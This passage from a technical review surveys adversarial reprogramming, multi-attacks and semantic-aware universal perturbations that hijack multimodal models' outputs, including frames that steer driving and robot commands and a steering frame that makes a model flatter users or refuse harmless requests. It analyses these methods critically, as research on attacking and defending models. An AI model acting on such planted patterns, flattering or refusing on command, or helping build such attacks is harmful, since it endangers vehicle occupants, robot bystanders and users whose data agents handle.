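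The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using averages and variances recorded during training. In an untrained network, these are still at their default values, which make the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić fed one batch of 50 random images through each untrained network to record sensible values, and left all the weights random. They also changed how the digit was combined with the program, instead stretching it to full size and blending it in at about 4.6 percent strength. Five of six networks then classified test digits with 88.8 to 91.8 percent accuracy, and ResNet-V2-152 reached 72.0 percent, so reprogramming does not require training, although training evidently helps.

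They also proved that reprogramming can work on a random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their model task, the two classes lie around opposite corners of a cube with many dimensions. The program switches off the hidden units that push the output towards the wrong class.

An example with three inputs and three units shows how this works. Let the network's output be:

max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂) − max(0, 2x₃)

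The correct answer is positive for (1, 1, 1) and negative for (−1, −1, −1). The network outputs 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 for the first and 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 for the second, so it gets the first wrong. The third unit causes the error by contributing −2. Adding the pattern (0, 0, −2) makes that unit's input negative in both cases, so it contributes 0 and the outputs become 1 and −1.

The proof assumes that the network has no more hidden units than inputs, so that some pattern can set every unit's bias as required. Under this and some milder conditions, the expected accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of inputs grows.

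The second theorem concerns networks trained for a very long time on a simple kind of data, in which inputs of the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs of different classes do not. In these networks, every hidden unit that remains active points in one of two directions, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. A fixed pattern can affect whether these units switch on, but it cannot reverse their effects. For some new tasks, accuracy therefore falls towards 50 percent, the level of random guessing, whichever pattern is used. Englert and Lazić did not test this prediction experimentally.

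Earlier experiments fit the prediction, though. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram networks trained on handwritten Chinese digits to classify the Arabic digits of MNIST. The tasks are similar, yet accuracy was only 19.1 and 21.8 percent on two networks. Networks trained on ImageNet classified the same Arabic digits with about 90 percent accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a small, simple dataset computes a simple function, with little that a program can repurpose.

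They explain success by how well the gradients for different images agree. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for image i with respect to the program, and g is the average over all images, then a linear approximation to the loss gives:

largest reduction in loss = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

Here g₁ to g_d are the entries of the average gradient, one for each pixel value the program can change by up to 1. If two images have gradients (3, −1) and (1, 2), the average is (2, 0.5) and the possible reduction is 2.5. If they have gradients (3, −1) and (−3, 1), the average is zero, so the possible reduction is also zero. This is another form of the linear impossibility, because in a two-class linear model, images that need to move in opposite directions have exactly opposed gradients.

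Across 14 combinations of network and task, Zheng and colleagues found that the agreement between gradients had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy when measured after computing the program, but no significant correlation when measured beforehand. Englert and Lazić reasonably object that a measure available only afterwards cannot predict success. The number of program pixels had a smaller effect. Shrinking the program from 224 pixels across to 64 reduced accuracy on Arabic digits from 90.6 to 70.6 percent for EfficientNet and from 90.1 to 76.5 percent for AlexNet.

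### Why a program is a poor attack on natural scenes

The attacker in these experiments controls the whole picture. The digits occupy less than 1 percent of it, and the attacker can set every pixel in the surrounding frame to any value, whereas the usual universal attacks change pixel values by up to 10 out of 255. An attacker trying to mislead a car's camera cannot shrink the street to a small square and surround it with such a frame.

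Elsayed and colleagues found that very small frames and nearly invisible programs still made Inception-v3 read digits, though less accurately. They also hid a shuffled digit and its program together as a faint change to an ordinary photograph. But they used the same photograph for every digit, so the answer depended on the hidden data rather than the scene. They were mainly concerned about theft of computing power, in which the attacker supplies the inputs and wants correct answers to them. For example, an attacker could make an online photo service solve the image puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts.

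Reprogramming has since become a way to adapt a trained model to a new task without changing its weights, and this work offers a better test on natural images. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a ResNet-18 classifier with a trained frame and ImageNet labels assigned at random to the new classes. This resembles an attacker's problem, because the assigned labels are unrelated to what the pictures show. Accuracy was 63.0 percent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 12.9 percent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.9 percent on a collection of car models. The average over 12 datasets was 27.2 percent.

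Improving the translation of the network's outputs raises these figures far more than improving the frame. The method of Li and colleagues leaves the frame at its starting values and learns a translation from all 1,000 logits to the new classes, which gives an average of 68.6 percent. Training the frame as well adds only 0.7 points. A learned translation does not help an attacker who wants someone else's system to act on a wrong label, because that system uses its own labels. With the labels fixed in advance, the pattern alone has to produce the intended labels, and on natural images it soon reaches its limits as the number of classes grows.

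### Multi-attacks: one pattern for a list of images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, used images of the ordinary kind at full size and gave each one its own target. For n images X₁ to Xₙ with targets t₁ to tₙ, the search looks for one pattern P that solves:

minimise (1/n) Σ H(f(Xᵢ + P), tᵢ)

H is again the cross-entropy, and f is the network. This is an ordinary targeted universal attack, except that each input has its own target. Fort used no special techniques and reported how large the patterns became instead of fixing a budget in advance.

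The main experiments attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Fort drew a random target for each picture from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For lists of up to about 160 pictures, 200 search steps were enough to make the model classify every picture as its target.

With longer lists, the search reached more targets in total but no longer all of them. Fort suggests that the search favours the easier images. The loss also keeps rewarding higher confidence on images that already get their target label, instead of improving those that do not. The clamped loss of 2020 ignores an image once its target leads by enough, so it might let the search reach every target on a longer list, but Fort did not try it.

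Several variations changed how many pictures one pattern could handle:

- **Resolution.** Patterns with more pixels reached more targets, and the largest change to any pixel value was smaller. It was still well above 8 out of 255, a common limit for a faint perturbation.
- **Ensembles.** Fort trained up to ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their logits. The more networks in the average, the fewer of 128 pictures a pattern could send to their targets.
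- **Random labels.** A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels was easier to attack than one trained on the correct labels. A network that has to memorise arbitrary labels probably divides the image space more finely, which would give a pattern more regions to reach.
- **Noise in place of pictures.** Samples of random noise with the same mean and spread as the pictures were just as easy to attack, so the method does not depend on recognisable content.

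Fort also tried to give different targets to 64 noisy copies of a single picture. The attack failed when there was little noise and the copies were nearly identical. With enough noise, the copies worked as well as 64 separate pictures, but by then the network no longer recognised the original picture in them. A pattern can easily give different answers to inputs that differ a great deal, but has trouble doing so for near-duplicates.

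The strength of a pattern can also determine the answer. Fort found a pattern that changed an aeroplane picture to a different chosen class at each multiple from 1 to 5. Another pattern gave a bird picture the same wrong label at every multiple from 1 to 60, and the label persisted up to about 160, beyond the range used in the search.

### The counting estimate

Fort used a simple model to estimate how many regions of different classes surround an image. Suppose that an attacker can choose among N perturbations, each leading to a different region, and that each perturbation gives an image one of C classes at random. The chance that a perturbation sends one image to its target is 1/C. If the images respond independently, the chance that it sends all n to their targets is (1/C)ⁿ. The attacker can expect at least one suitable perturbation if:

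N · (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, which gives n ≤ log N / log C

With a million perturbations and ten classes, n would be at most 6. Conversely, an attack on n images implies N = Cⁿ. With C = 1,000, N is 10³⁰⁰ for 100 images and 10⁴⁸⁰ for 160. Fort concludes that a defender cannot hope to find all these regions and add them to the training data with correct labels.

The conclusion about defence seems right, but the number is doubtful. Images do not respond to a perturbation independently of one another, since ordinary universal perturbations send most of them to the same few labels. The model also uses the number of regions around one image as the number of distinct perturbations available for all the images, and this count can be far too low. Suppose a pattern has two pixel values, v₁ and v₂. A whale picture changes class when v₁ reaches 1, and a truck picture changes class when v₂ reaches 1. Each picture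 has only two regions around it, so the formula with N = 2 and C = 2 gives a limit of one controlled picture. But the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce all four combinations of labels, so the attacker can control both.

With more pixel values, the same construction could control one picture per value, while each picture still had only two regions. This works because different pictures respond to different directions, which a linear two-class model does not allow. A successful multi-attack therefore does not by itself show that 10³⁰⁰ regions surround each image.

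Fort's next paper instead compared the number of values an attacker controls with the amount of output to be forced. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added a perturbation to the internal numbers, or activations, with which a language model represents the first few tokens of a text. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes.) The aim was to make the model continue the text with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that succeeded about half the time followed the rule:

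t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker can change, f is the fraction of their activations the attacker uses, κ is a constant for each model, and n is the number of different texts the same perturbation has to work for, each with its own continuation. The texts share a fixed total amount of control. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 119, so changing the activations of one token could dictate about 119 tokens of output for one text, or about 15 for each of eight texts. Fort tested this for up to eight texts.

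In the image experiments in *Multi-attacks*, the number of pictures appeared to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution, judging by eye from the plots. If it were proportional to the number of pixel values, it would quadruple when the resolution doubled in each direction.

Control over images was also much less efficient. Choosing one of 1,000 labels for each of 160 pictures takes about 1,600 bits, and the pattern had 150,528 pixel values, or about 94 per bit. Controlling the 1.4-billion-parameter language model took only about one activation value per bit. But the image search still succeeded completely with 160 pictures within 200 steps, so the true capacity may be larger.

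### Generalising and memorising

Li and colleagues state in *Semantic Router* that multi-attacks work only on the images used to compute them. Fort's experiments do not directly test this, because Fort measured success only on those images. With random targets, a test on new images would have no correct answer. Two pictures of frogs on the same list could have "laptop" and "daisy" as targets, and nothing would determine the target of a third frog. An attacker therefore has to know the exact images in advance, a restriction that universal perturbations were meant to remove.

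In reprogramming, every picture of a 3 has the same target, so the pattern can exploit what those pictures have in common. The frames for MNIST also probably did not just memorise their training data. By Fort's estimate, a pattern that can set 160 labels among 1,000 classes could set about 480 among ten. The estimate is rough, but even ten times as many would be far short of the 60,000 MNIST training images, nearly all of which the reprogrammed networks classified correctly.

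Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, made the connection between flexibility and generalisation precise. Let Π(m) be the largest number of different lists of labels that the available patterns can produce on m inputs. If the attacker translates labels in a fixed way and finds the best pattern for n training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new inputs exceeds that of the best possible pattern by at most about:

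constant × √(log Π(2n) / n)

If Π(m) grows like a power of m, its logarithm grows slowly, so the excess error shrinks towards zero as n increases. If the patterns can produce every possible list, then Π(2n) is C²ⁿ and the expression stays at a constant multiple of √(2 log C), however many examples the attacker adds. That value is above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate. This appears to be the case for multi-attacks on lists of up to about 160 images, so a perfect fit to such a list is no evidence about new images. A good fit starts to be evidence when there are many more examples than a pattern can fit arbitrarily.

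Neither reprogramming nor multi-attacks produced a fixed pattern that sends unseen natural photographs of different classes to different chosen labels. Such a pattern would need to have consistent targets for each class, as in reprogramming, and work on ordinary full-size images, as multi-attacks do. Benz and colleagues had only limited success with this in 2020, and later work on semantic-aware perturbations addressed the same problem in multimodal models.

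## One perturbation that sends different scenes to different answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, found fixed patterns that make a multimodal model give one chosen answer for photographs of one class and a different chosen answer for photographs of another. Unlike a multi-attack, such a pattern also works on photographs the attacker did not use to compute it. When the pattern was a narrow frame around the picture, the open model Qwen2.5-VL gave the intended answer for 93 percent of new photographs with two possible target answers, and for 66 percent with five.

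Li and colleagues call the pattern a semantic-aware universal perturbation (SAUP). They presented a revised version of their paper, *Semantic Router*, at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, and it includes a theory of when such patterns can exist. The experiments are more convincing than the theory, but they cover a much narrower situation than the paper's main example, in which an attacker sticks a frame on a car's camera and steers the car to a chosen destination.

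### A separate target text for each kind of scene

The attacker sorts sample images into classes and chooses a target text t_c for each class c. The search then looks for one pattern δ that solves:

minimise E[ L( f(A(x, δ), p), t_c ) ], where A(x, δ) = x · (1 − r) + δ · r

Here x is an image of class c, p is the user's prompt, f is the model, and E is the average over sample images from all the classes. The mask r is 1 on the pixels that the pattern may replace and 0 elsewhere. As in reprogramming, the target depends on the class of the input. But here the photograph fills nearly the whole picture, and the model gives the answer directly, so the attacker doesn't need a table to translate its output.

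Li and colleagues used two masks, a frame 6 pixels wide and a set of four square corner patches, each 20 pixels across. They give the frame's area as 7,056 pixels, which implies pictures of 300 by 300 pixels. The frame would then cover about 8 percent of the picture and the corner patches under 2 percent. Within the mask, pixels can take any value, and a person would easily see the pattern.

They attacked three open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, with full access to each. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the target text word for word. This standard is far stricter than the similarity scores used in the tests on GPT-4o and Claude.

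### A large shared shift and a small deflection

Earlier results made such an attack seem unlikely to work. When the KAIST group added its "sea lion" pattern to a photograph of a lorikeet, the photograph had almost no influence on the output. Li and colleagues argue that this small influence can be enough if the pattern moves every image to a region where slight differences determine which of the attacker's targets the model outputs.

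Suppose a model summarises each input with two features. The pattern alone has features (20, 0). Adding a photograph of a truck changes this to (20, 1), and adding one of a mountain changes it to (20, −1). If, near (20, 0), the model answers "promontory" when the second feature is positive and "crayfish" when it is negative, it will label the truck "promontory" and the mountain "crayfish". The photograph determines which of the two answers the model gives, even though it contributes only a twentieth as much as the pattern.

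To look for this arrangement in a real model, the researchers computed a pattern for LLaVA that was meant to send each of five ImageNet classes to its own one-word target. They recorded the features in the model's second-to-last layer for 20 images per class, with and without the pattern. They plotted these features using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. The clean images were widely scattered, while the perturbed images formed a compact group far from them. Within this group, each class had its own smaller cluster, with high confidence for that class's target.

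The same arrangement appeared in all three models with two to nine classes. Within a cluster, the average cosine similarity between features was at least 0.95. This is not very surprising, because the model computes its output scores directly from features this late in the network, and images that lead to the same word must have something in common there. Li and colleagues also cite the strongly negative similarity between clean and perturbed images, but principal component analysis could produce this for any two well-separated groups of equal size, because it normally subtracts the overall mean first and so puts them on opposite sides of zero. The plot for LLaVA is better evidence for their account, because the perturbed images lie close together while the clean ones are widely scattered.

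They express the account as a first-order formula:

φ(δ + x) ≈ φ(δ) + J_δ x

φ gives the model's features for an input. J_δ is the Jacobian at the pattern, a matrix that records how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The term φ(δ) is the shared shift, which Li and colleagues picture as the effect of adding the pattern to a completely black image, and J_δ x is the deflection. The formula reverses the usual roles, since it treats the pattern as the starting point and the photograph as the small change.

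The argument that rules out this attack on linear models relies on their Jacobian being the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the Jacobian depends on the perturbation δ, so the attacker's choice of δ also determines how the model responds to the rest of the picture.

### How far the model must pull two scenes apart

A condition on the Jacobian follows from this formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be two images, and let z₁ and z₂ be the features that would produce their targets. If the pattern sends each image exactly to its target, then:

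φ(δ) + J_δ x₁ = z₁ and φ(δ) + J_δ x₂ = z₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the shared shift:

J_δ (x₁ − x₂) = z₁ − z₂

The spectral norm ‖J_δ‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. It therefore has to satisfy:

‖J_δ‖₂ ≥ ‖z₁ − z₂‖₂ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

Li and colleagues state this as a theorem about the hardest pair of images. If two targets are 30 units apart in feature space, and the photographs of a truck and a mountain are 150 units apart in pixel space, the Jacobian has to stretch some direction by a factor of at least 0.2. For two nearly identical video frames only 10 units apart, the minimum factor rises to 3. Fort had similar difficulty giving different labels to nearly identical copies of one picture.

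The bound assumes that each image must reach one exact point, but the attack only requires the model to rank the right words first, which happens throughout a region of feature space. In the two-feature example, the truck and the mountain were only 2 units apart after the shift, which was enough because the two regions touched. An attack can therefore succeed even when the shifted images are much closer together than the two target embeddings.

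The bound also measures the difference between two pictures in pixels, which is only weakly related to their difference in meaning. A red truck at noon and a white truck in snow may be further apart in pixels than the white truck and a snowy mountain. The attacker needs a Jacobian that nearly removes the difference between the two trucks but amplifies the one between truck and mountain. A Jacobian that amplified only differences in overall brightness could satisfy the bound and still be useless to the attacker.

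The driving experiments suggest that stretching is not the main obstacle in practice. The images in each trajectory come from one continuous video, and several classes look very similar, yet on InternVL3 the patterns reached all their targets on the images used to compute them. They failed on many held-out images, but the bound does not address generalisation to new images.

### Whether a photograph counts as a small change

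The formula is accurate only if adding the photograph changes the input by a small amount. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a photograph to the pattern, as δ + αv, where v is the normalised photograph and α sets its magnitude. They then compared the model's true features with the formula's prediction. A relative error of 0.2 means the difference between the two is a fifth as long as the true feature vector. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target.

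| Model | Magnitude α | Relative error | Cosine similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 7.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 2.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| InternVL3 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| InternVL3 | 50 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
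| InternVL3 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

If v has length 1, a real photograph's place in this table depends on its L2 norm, which equals α. ImageNet photographs have an average norm of about 50,000 with pixel values from 0 to 255, or about 196 with values from 0 to 1. The models first shift and rescale pixel values so that they vary around zero with a spread of roughly 1, which gives a picture with 150,528 values a norm of about 388. On either of the last two scales, a real photograph has a magnitude in the hundreds.

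The losses are consistent with this estimate. At a magnitude of 1, the loss is about the same as for the pattern alone, so a photograph this faint does not affect the answer. The loss falls clearly only when the magnitude reaches 50 for LLaVA and Qwen, and 200 for InternVL3. Since the attack works on real photographs, their magnitudes must be at the high end of the table.

The formula is very inaccurate at that end. Its relative error on LLaVA is 0.91, only slightly better than the error of 1 that comes from predicting zero for every feature. Li and colleagues conclude that the approximation still offers qualitative guidance at these magnitudes, because the predicted and true features point in moderately similar directions. But the prediction includes the shared shift φ(δ), which dominates the features of every perturbed image. Some of the similarity could come from that term alone, even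 if the Jacobian predicted the deflection poorly. Comparing the true features with φ(δ) alone would settle whether it does.

The formula is therefore accurate only when the photograph is too faint to matter, and not under the conditions where the attack works. The observation of a shared shift and separate clusters still stands, because the researchers measured both directly. But the Jacobian at the pattern cannot explain in any detail why a truck goes to one cluster and a mountain to another.

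A weaker form of the bound still holds. For any two inputs, the distance between their features is at most the distance between the inputs times the largest stretch anywhere on the straight line connecting them, so the theorem is true if that largest stretch replaces the stretch at the pattern itself. That largest stretch, however, is not a property of the pattern that an attacker could easily compute, and the bound is still only a necessary condition, which is little help in predicting which attacks will succeed.

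### The search and its two parts

Li and colleagues call their search method SORT. It adjusts the pattern in a different space from an ordinary targeted search and uses a different loss.

Before a multimodal model processes a picture, it normalizes every pixel value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. SORT adjusts the pattern in these normalized values and converts it back to ordinary pixel values at the end. At every update, it clips the pattern to the range that valid pixel values would produce, so nothing is lost in the conversion.

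The loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a margin loss that separates the targets from one another:

L = L_CE + λ · L_margin

L_margin = average over i ≠ c of max( 0, m − P(t_c) + P(t_i) )

P(t_c) is the probability of the intended target, P(t_i) is the probability of another target, and m is the lead the attacker wants the intended target to have. Suppose m = 0.3, the intended target has a probability of 0.5, and two other targets have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The first trails by only 0.1, which is 0.2 short of the desired lead, so it contributes 0.2. The second trails by 0.4 and contributes nothing. The margin loss is the average of the two contributions, 0.1.

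The researchers added this term because patterns trained with cross-entropy alone often made the model assign high confidence to every target at once. The model then sometimes produced the wrong class's target, or began with one target and continued with another.

To measure what each part contributes, they removed them in turn. They also tried an earlier method for hijacking a model's output with an image, which uses neither part. The table gives success on new images with the frame, for two targets and then for five:

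| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0% / 11% | 0% / 3% | 83% / 76% |
| SORT in ordinary pixel space | 0% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 78% / 73% |
| SORT without the margin loss | 93% / 57% | 93% / 57% | 97% / 76% |
| Full SORT | 95% / 63% | 93% / 66% | 98% / 80% |

The choice of space matters far more than the margin loss. Success falls by an average of 49.5 percentage points across both masks and all three models without the chosen space. The margin loss makes little difference with two targets and adds between 4 and 9 points with five targets and a frame.

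On InternVL3, though, the earlier method already works well. With corner patches and five targets, it succeeds on 84 percent of new images, two points more than full SORT, so these patterns can be found for InternVL3 without the new algorithm.

Li and colleagues say that normalisation makes the loss smoother and gives different directions more similar scales. But normalisation only shifts and rescales each colour channel, so it cannot remove any local minimum. It does change the step size. With a typical standard deviation of 0.27, one plain gradient step in the normalised space equals a step in pixel space with a learning rate about 14 times smaller. If both versions used the same learning rate, the pixel-space version may have failed because its steps were too large. This would also explain why, for LLaVA with corner patches, the earlier method succeeds on 3 percent of images with two targets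 but 47 percent with five. A lack of capacity would not explain that result, because five targets are harder than two.

### How many answers one pattern can control

An ordinary universal perturbation that always produced the same target would already be right for half of the images when there are two equally common classes, and for a fifth when there are five. The "fixed answer" column gives this rate for comparison. The other columns give success on new ImageNet photographs with a 6-pixel frame and one-word targets:

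| Targets | Fixed answer | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 25% | 64% | 61% | 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| 6 | 17% | 58% | 53% | 64% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 41% | 26% | 61% |

Qwen's rate falls from 77 percent with three targets to 31 percent with nine. A pattern that fully controlled three of the nine classes and none of the others would score about 31 percent too. All of these rates are well above what a fixed answer would score, so the patterns' effect clearly depends on what the pictures show.

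The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers computed each pattern from 50 images per class and tested it on 20 others per class, so the 93 percent for two targets comes from 37 of 40 images. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 97 percent. The rise on Qwen from 61 percent with four targets to 66 percent with five is well within this uncertainty. For LLaVA with two targets, the paper lists both 95 and 85 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

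Corner patches seem to fail abruptly as the number of targets grows. With six targets, they succeed on 61 percent of new images on LLaVA and 37 percent on Qwen. With eight, they succeed on none on either model, though they still succeed on 49 percent on InternVL3. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited capacity of a pattern with only 1,600 pixels.

Limited capacity cannot explain a success rate of zero. If the eight classes included the previous six, the attacker could reuse the six-target pattern, ignore the two new classes and still succeed on about 46 percent of images on LLaVA. The eight-target patterns also failed on every training image, whereas the six-target patterns had succeeded on 75 percent of them on LLaVA and 56 percent on Qwen. The search for an eight-target pattern probably got stuck, as it did in ordinary pixel space.

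Capacity may well contribute to the gradual decline in the other columns, and larger patterns do help. But the number of pixels is not the whole explanation either. The next table arranges the masks by area and gives success on new images with four targets and then with eight. (The areas of the narrowest and widest frames assume the same 300-by-300 pictures.)

| Mask | Pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
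|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patches, 20 pixels | 1,600 | 69% / 0% | 43% / 0% | 80% / 49% |
| Corner patches, 30 pixels | 3,600 | 90% / 37% | 79% / 33% | 91% / 54% |
| Frame, 4 pixels | 4,736 | 31% / 22% | 30% / 16% | 64% / 29% |
| Corner patches, 40 pixels | 6,400 | 94% / 51% | 86% / 58% | 99% / 69% |
| Frame, 6 pixels | 7,056 | 64% / 41% | 61% / 26% | 81% / 61% |
| Frame, 8 pixels | 9,344 | 93% / 56% | 84% / 43% | 94% / 59% |

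The 40-pixel corner patches beat the 6-pixel frame in every column, despite using fewer pixels. With four targets, even the smallest corner patches beat the narrowest frame, which has three times their area. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that these models cut a picture into small squares before processing it. A corner patch can fill whole squares, while a narrow frame covers only a strip of each square along the edge.

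### Whole sentences as targets

A target can also be a sentence. In one example, the same pattern makes the model describe an image of a truck with a poetic line about silence over a landscape, and an image of a mountain with a statement about the role of crayfish in aquatic ecosystems. With two targets of ten words each, the patterns produced the exact text for an average of 83 percent of new images. With two targets of 15 words, the rate was 78 percent for Qwen and 83 percent for InternVL3.

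With five targets of four words each, the average was 54 percent. Two ten-word targets and five four-word targets both amount to 20 words of forced text, so the number of scenes to distinguish seems to limit the attack more than the amount of text. The difficult part is getting the model to start the right sentence, because once it has produced the first few words, the rest follows fairly naturally, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

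These results differ sharply from those of Liu and Lao, whose faint universal patterns almost never produced the exact target phrase. Li and colleagues instead optimised a visible pattern directly for each model's output. A universal pattern can evidently control the text exactly if the attacker has full access to the model and can freely fill a region of the image.

### Road scenes and robot tasks

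ImageNet classes such as trucks and mountains are easy to tell apart, but a car or robot more often has to distinguish scenes that share most of their content. For example, a robot may see a knife alone in one scene and a knife beside a person in another. An attacker might want it to hold the knife in the first scene and throw it in the second.

To test such cases, Li and colleagues assembled Real Image Sequence Trajectories (RIST), a dataset of more than 1,000 images. They divided each of 15 driving videos into five kinds of scene and each of 13 videos from a robot's wrist camera into two, then kept ten images of each kind from each video. For the targets, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, to select the most dangerous plausible action for each scene, such as "accelerate" or "merge".

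On new images, the patterns produced the right one of five driving commands 62 percent of the time on average over the three models, and the right one of two robot commands 72 percent of the time. The driving result is stronger because always giving the same command would be right for only 20 percent of the driving images, compared with 50 percent of the robot images. The 72 percent average could also come from patterns that switched perfectly in 44 percent of the robot videos and gave one constant answer in the rest.

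The training sets were small. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, half the images of each kind went into training, which gives five per kind and 25 per driving video, although the main text mentions 50. On InternVL3, the driving patterns succeeded on 100 percent of the training images and 61 percent of the test images. The ImageNet experiments showed a similar gap with few training images. With a frame and two targets, LLaVA's success on new images rose from 10 percent with ten training images per class to 53 percent with 20 and 95 percent with 50.

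The test is also easier than one on new scenes, because the test images come from the same videos as the training images and show the same crossing or kitchen from a slightly different position. An attacker who wanted comparable results on a real road would have to film that road beforehand. The experiment does not show whether a pattern trained at one crossing would work at another.

The 2025 title refers to hijacking a "decision chain", in which several wrong decisions in a row lead to the attacker's goal. If each of five decisions had an independent 62 percent chance of going as planned, all five would do so only about 9 percent of the time. Success in a real chain could be higher, because a moving camera captures each scene many times, or lower, because a single wrong turn would take the car away from the filmed route. The ICML version describes the experiments more accurately by referring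 to several "stateless" decisions, meaning that the model processes each image without using the previous ones.

### Unfamiliar prompts, scenes and models

A universal pattern for a multimodal model should also work with questions that weren't used in training. The researchers trained patterns for two targets with 50 prompts and tested them with ten others, such as "What colors dominate the image?" Averaged over both masks, the patterns still succeeded on about 84 percent of new images for both Qwen and InternVL3, but success fell to about 14 percent for LLaVA.

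On LLaVA, the failure was nearly as bad on the training images, where no prompt gave a rate above 38 percent. The pattern's effect therefore depended on the wording of the prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen and InternVL3 are more vulnerable because their developers trained the image encoder and the language model together, whereas LLaVA's developers kept the encoder fixed. They do not test this difference in isolation, and the three models differ in many other ways.

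Every test image belonged to one of the classes used to compute the pattern. For an attack on a camera, this is perhaps the most important gap in the experiments, since most of what a camera captures will belong to none of those classes. The shared-shift explanation suggests that the pattern would move these images to the same distant region as all the others, where their content would deflect them towards one of the targets or some mixture of words. A car would receive commands to accelerate or merge on stretches of road the attacker never considered, and its owner would soon notice a fault.

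The objective has no term to prevent this. An attacker could presumably add one like the KAIST group's loss for spared classes, but the pattern would then have to leave most images near their usual features while moving images from a few classes far from theirs. This conflicts with the large shift of every image that the attack seems to rely on.

The patterns did not transfer between the three models, so the attacker needs the parameters of the model under attack. The experiments were also entirely digital, and Li and colleagues name lighting and motion blur as open problems for a printed frame. Neither problem arises when the target is an agent that reads screenshots, because a web page can display a frame exactly as the attacker designed it. The paper mentions a page that makes such an agent upload private data and then press "submit", but only as a possibility.

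### Related attacks published in 2026

Later attacks with a single pattern have mostly aimed for one effect in every scene. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) again uses a frame, but to change the model's general behaviour, for example so that the model flatters the user or refuses harmless requests. It first finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the behaviour, then trains the frame to shift the activations along this direction while disturbing them as little as possible in all others.

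This is almost the opposite of the shift that Li and colleagues observed, in which the pattern overwhelms the photograph. Under a steering frame, the model can still use the picture and the question, so its answers vary with the input. The attacker chooses the general character of these answers but not their specific content, and needs a separate frame for each behaviour.

Researchers have often studied these attacks on robots, because a robot policy turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) repainted a plate or a bowl in a simulator so that the same object would disrupt ten different tasks. They used the same target for every task, an upward movement of the arm. Average task success fell from 90.0 to 48.4 percent.

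Much of this effect was disruption rather than control. On one policy, OpenVLA, the repainted bowl lowered success from 84 to 25 percent in one set of tasks, but Dai and colleagues' measure of movement towards the target was slightly negative. A bowl covered in random noise also lowered success, to 53 percent. On the other policy, π0.5, the textures shifted the arm's movements in the chosen direction in all four settings.

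*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that similarly aims to produce one chosen action whenever the robot can see it. The patch in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) is untargeted and only has to make tasks fail, including on policies the attacker cannot inspect.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) comes closer to a choice between outcomes. Its patch disrupts the robot's handling of a particular object, which the attacker selects by where they place the patch. A semantic-aware pattern, by contrast, stays in place, and the scene determines the outcome.

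Experiments in *TRAP* (2026) suggest that the content of the scene can also hinder a fixed pattern. *TRAP* searched for one patch that would hijack a robot under many instructions. Such a patch was hard to find when the instructions concerned objects in view, such as "grasp the apple" with an apple in the scene, and much easier to find when they concerned objects that were not there.

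## Defences, image processing and physical conditions

Most of the success rates so far come from undefended networks that receive each perturbed image exactly as the attacker made it. One defence is to train the network on images that carry universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F in 2017. They computed a pool of ten patterns and trained the network for five more passes through its training images, adding a random pattern from the pool to each image with a probability of one half. A new pattern computed for the retrained network had a fooling ratio of 76.2 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for the original network. Repeating the procedure with ten new patterns raised the ratio to 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent.

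Retraining on the pool fails because the attacker can use a pattern outside it. The curvature theory predicts a subspace of universal patterns. Suppose this subspace has 100 dimensions, and retraining makes the network completely insensitive to ten perpendicular directions in it. On average, a random vector in the subspace has a tenth of its squared length along those ten directions. The attacker can remove that part and keep about 95 percent of the vector's length.

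### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

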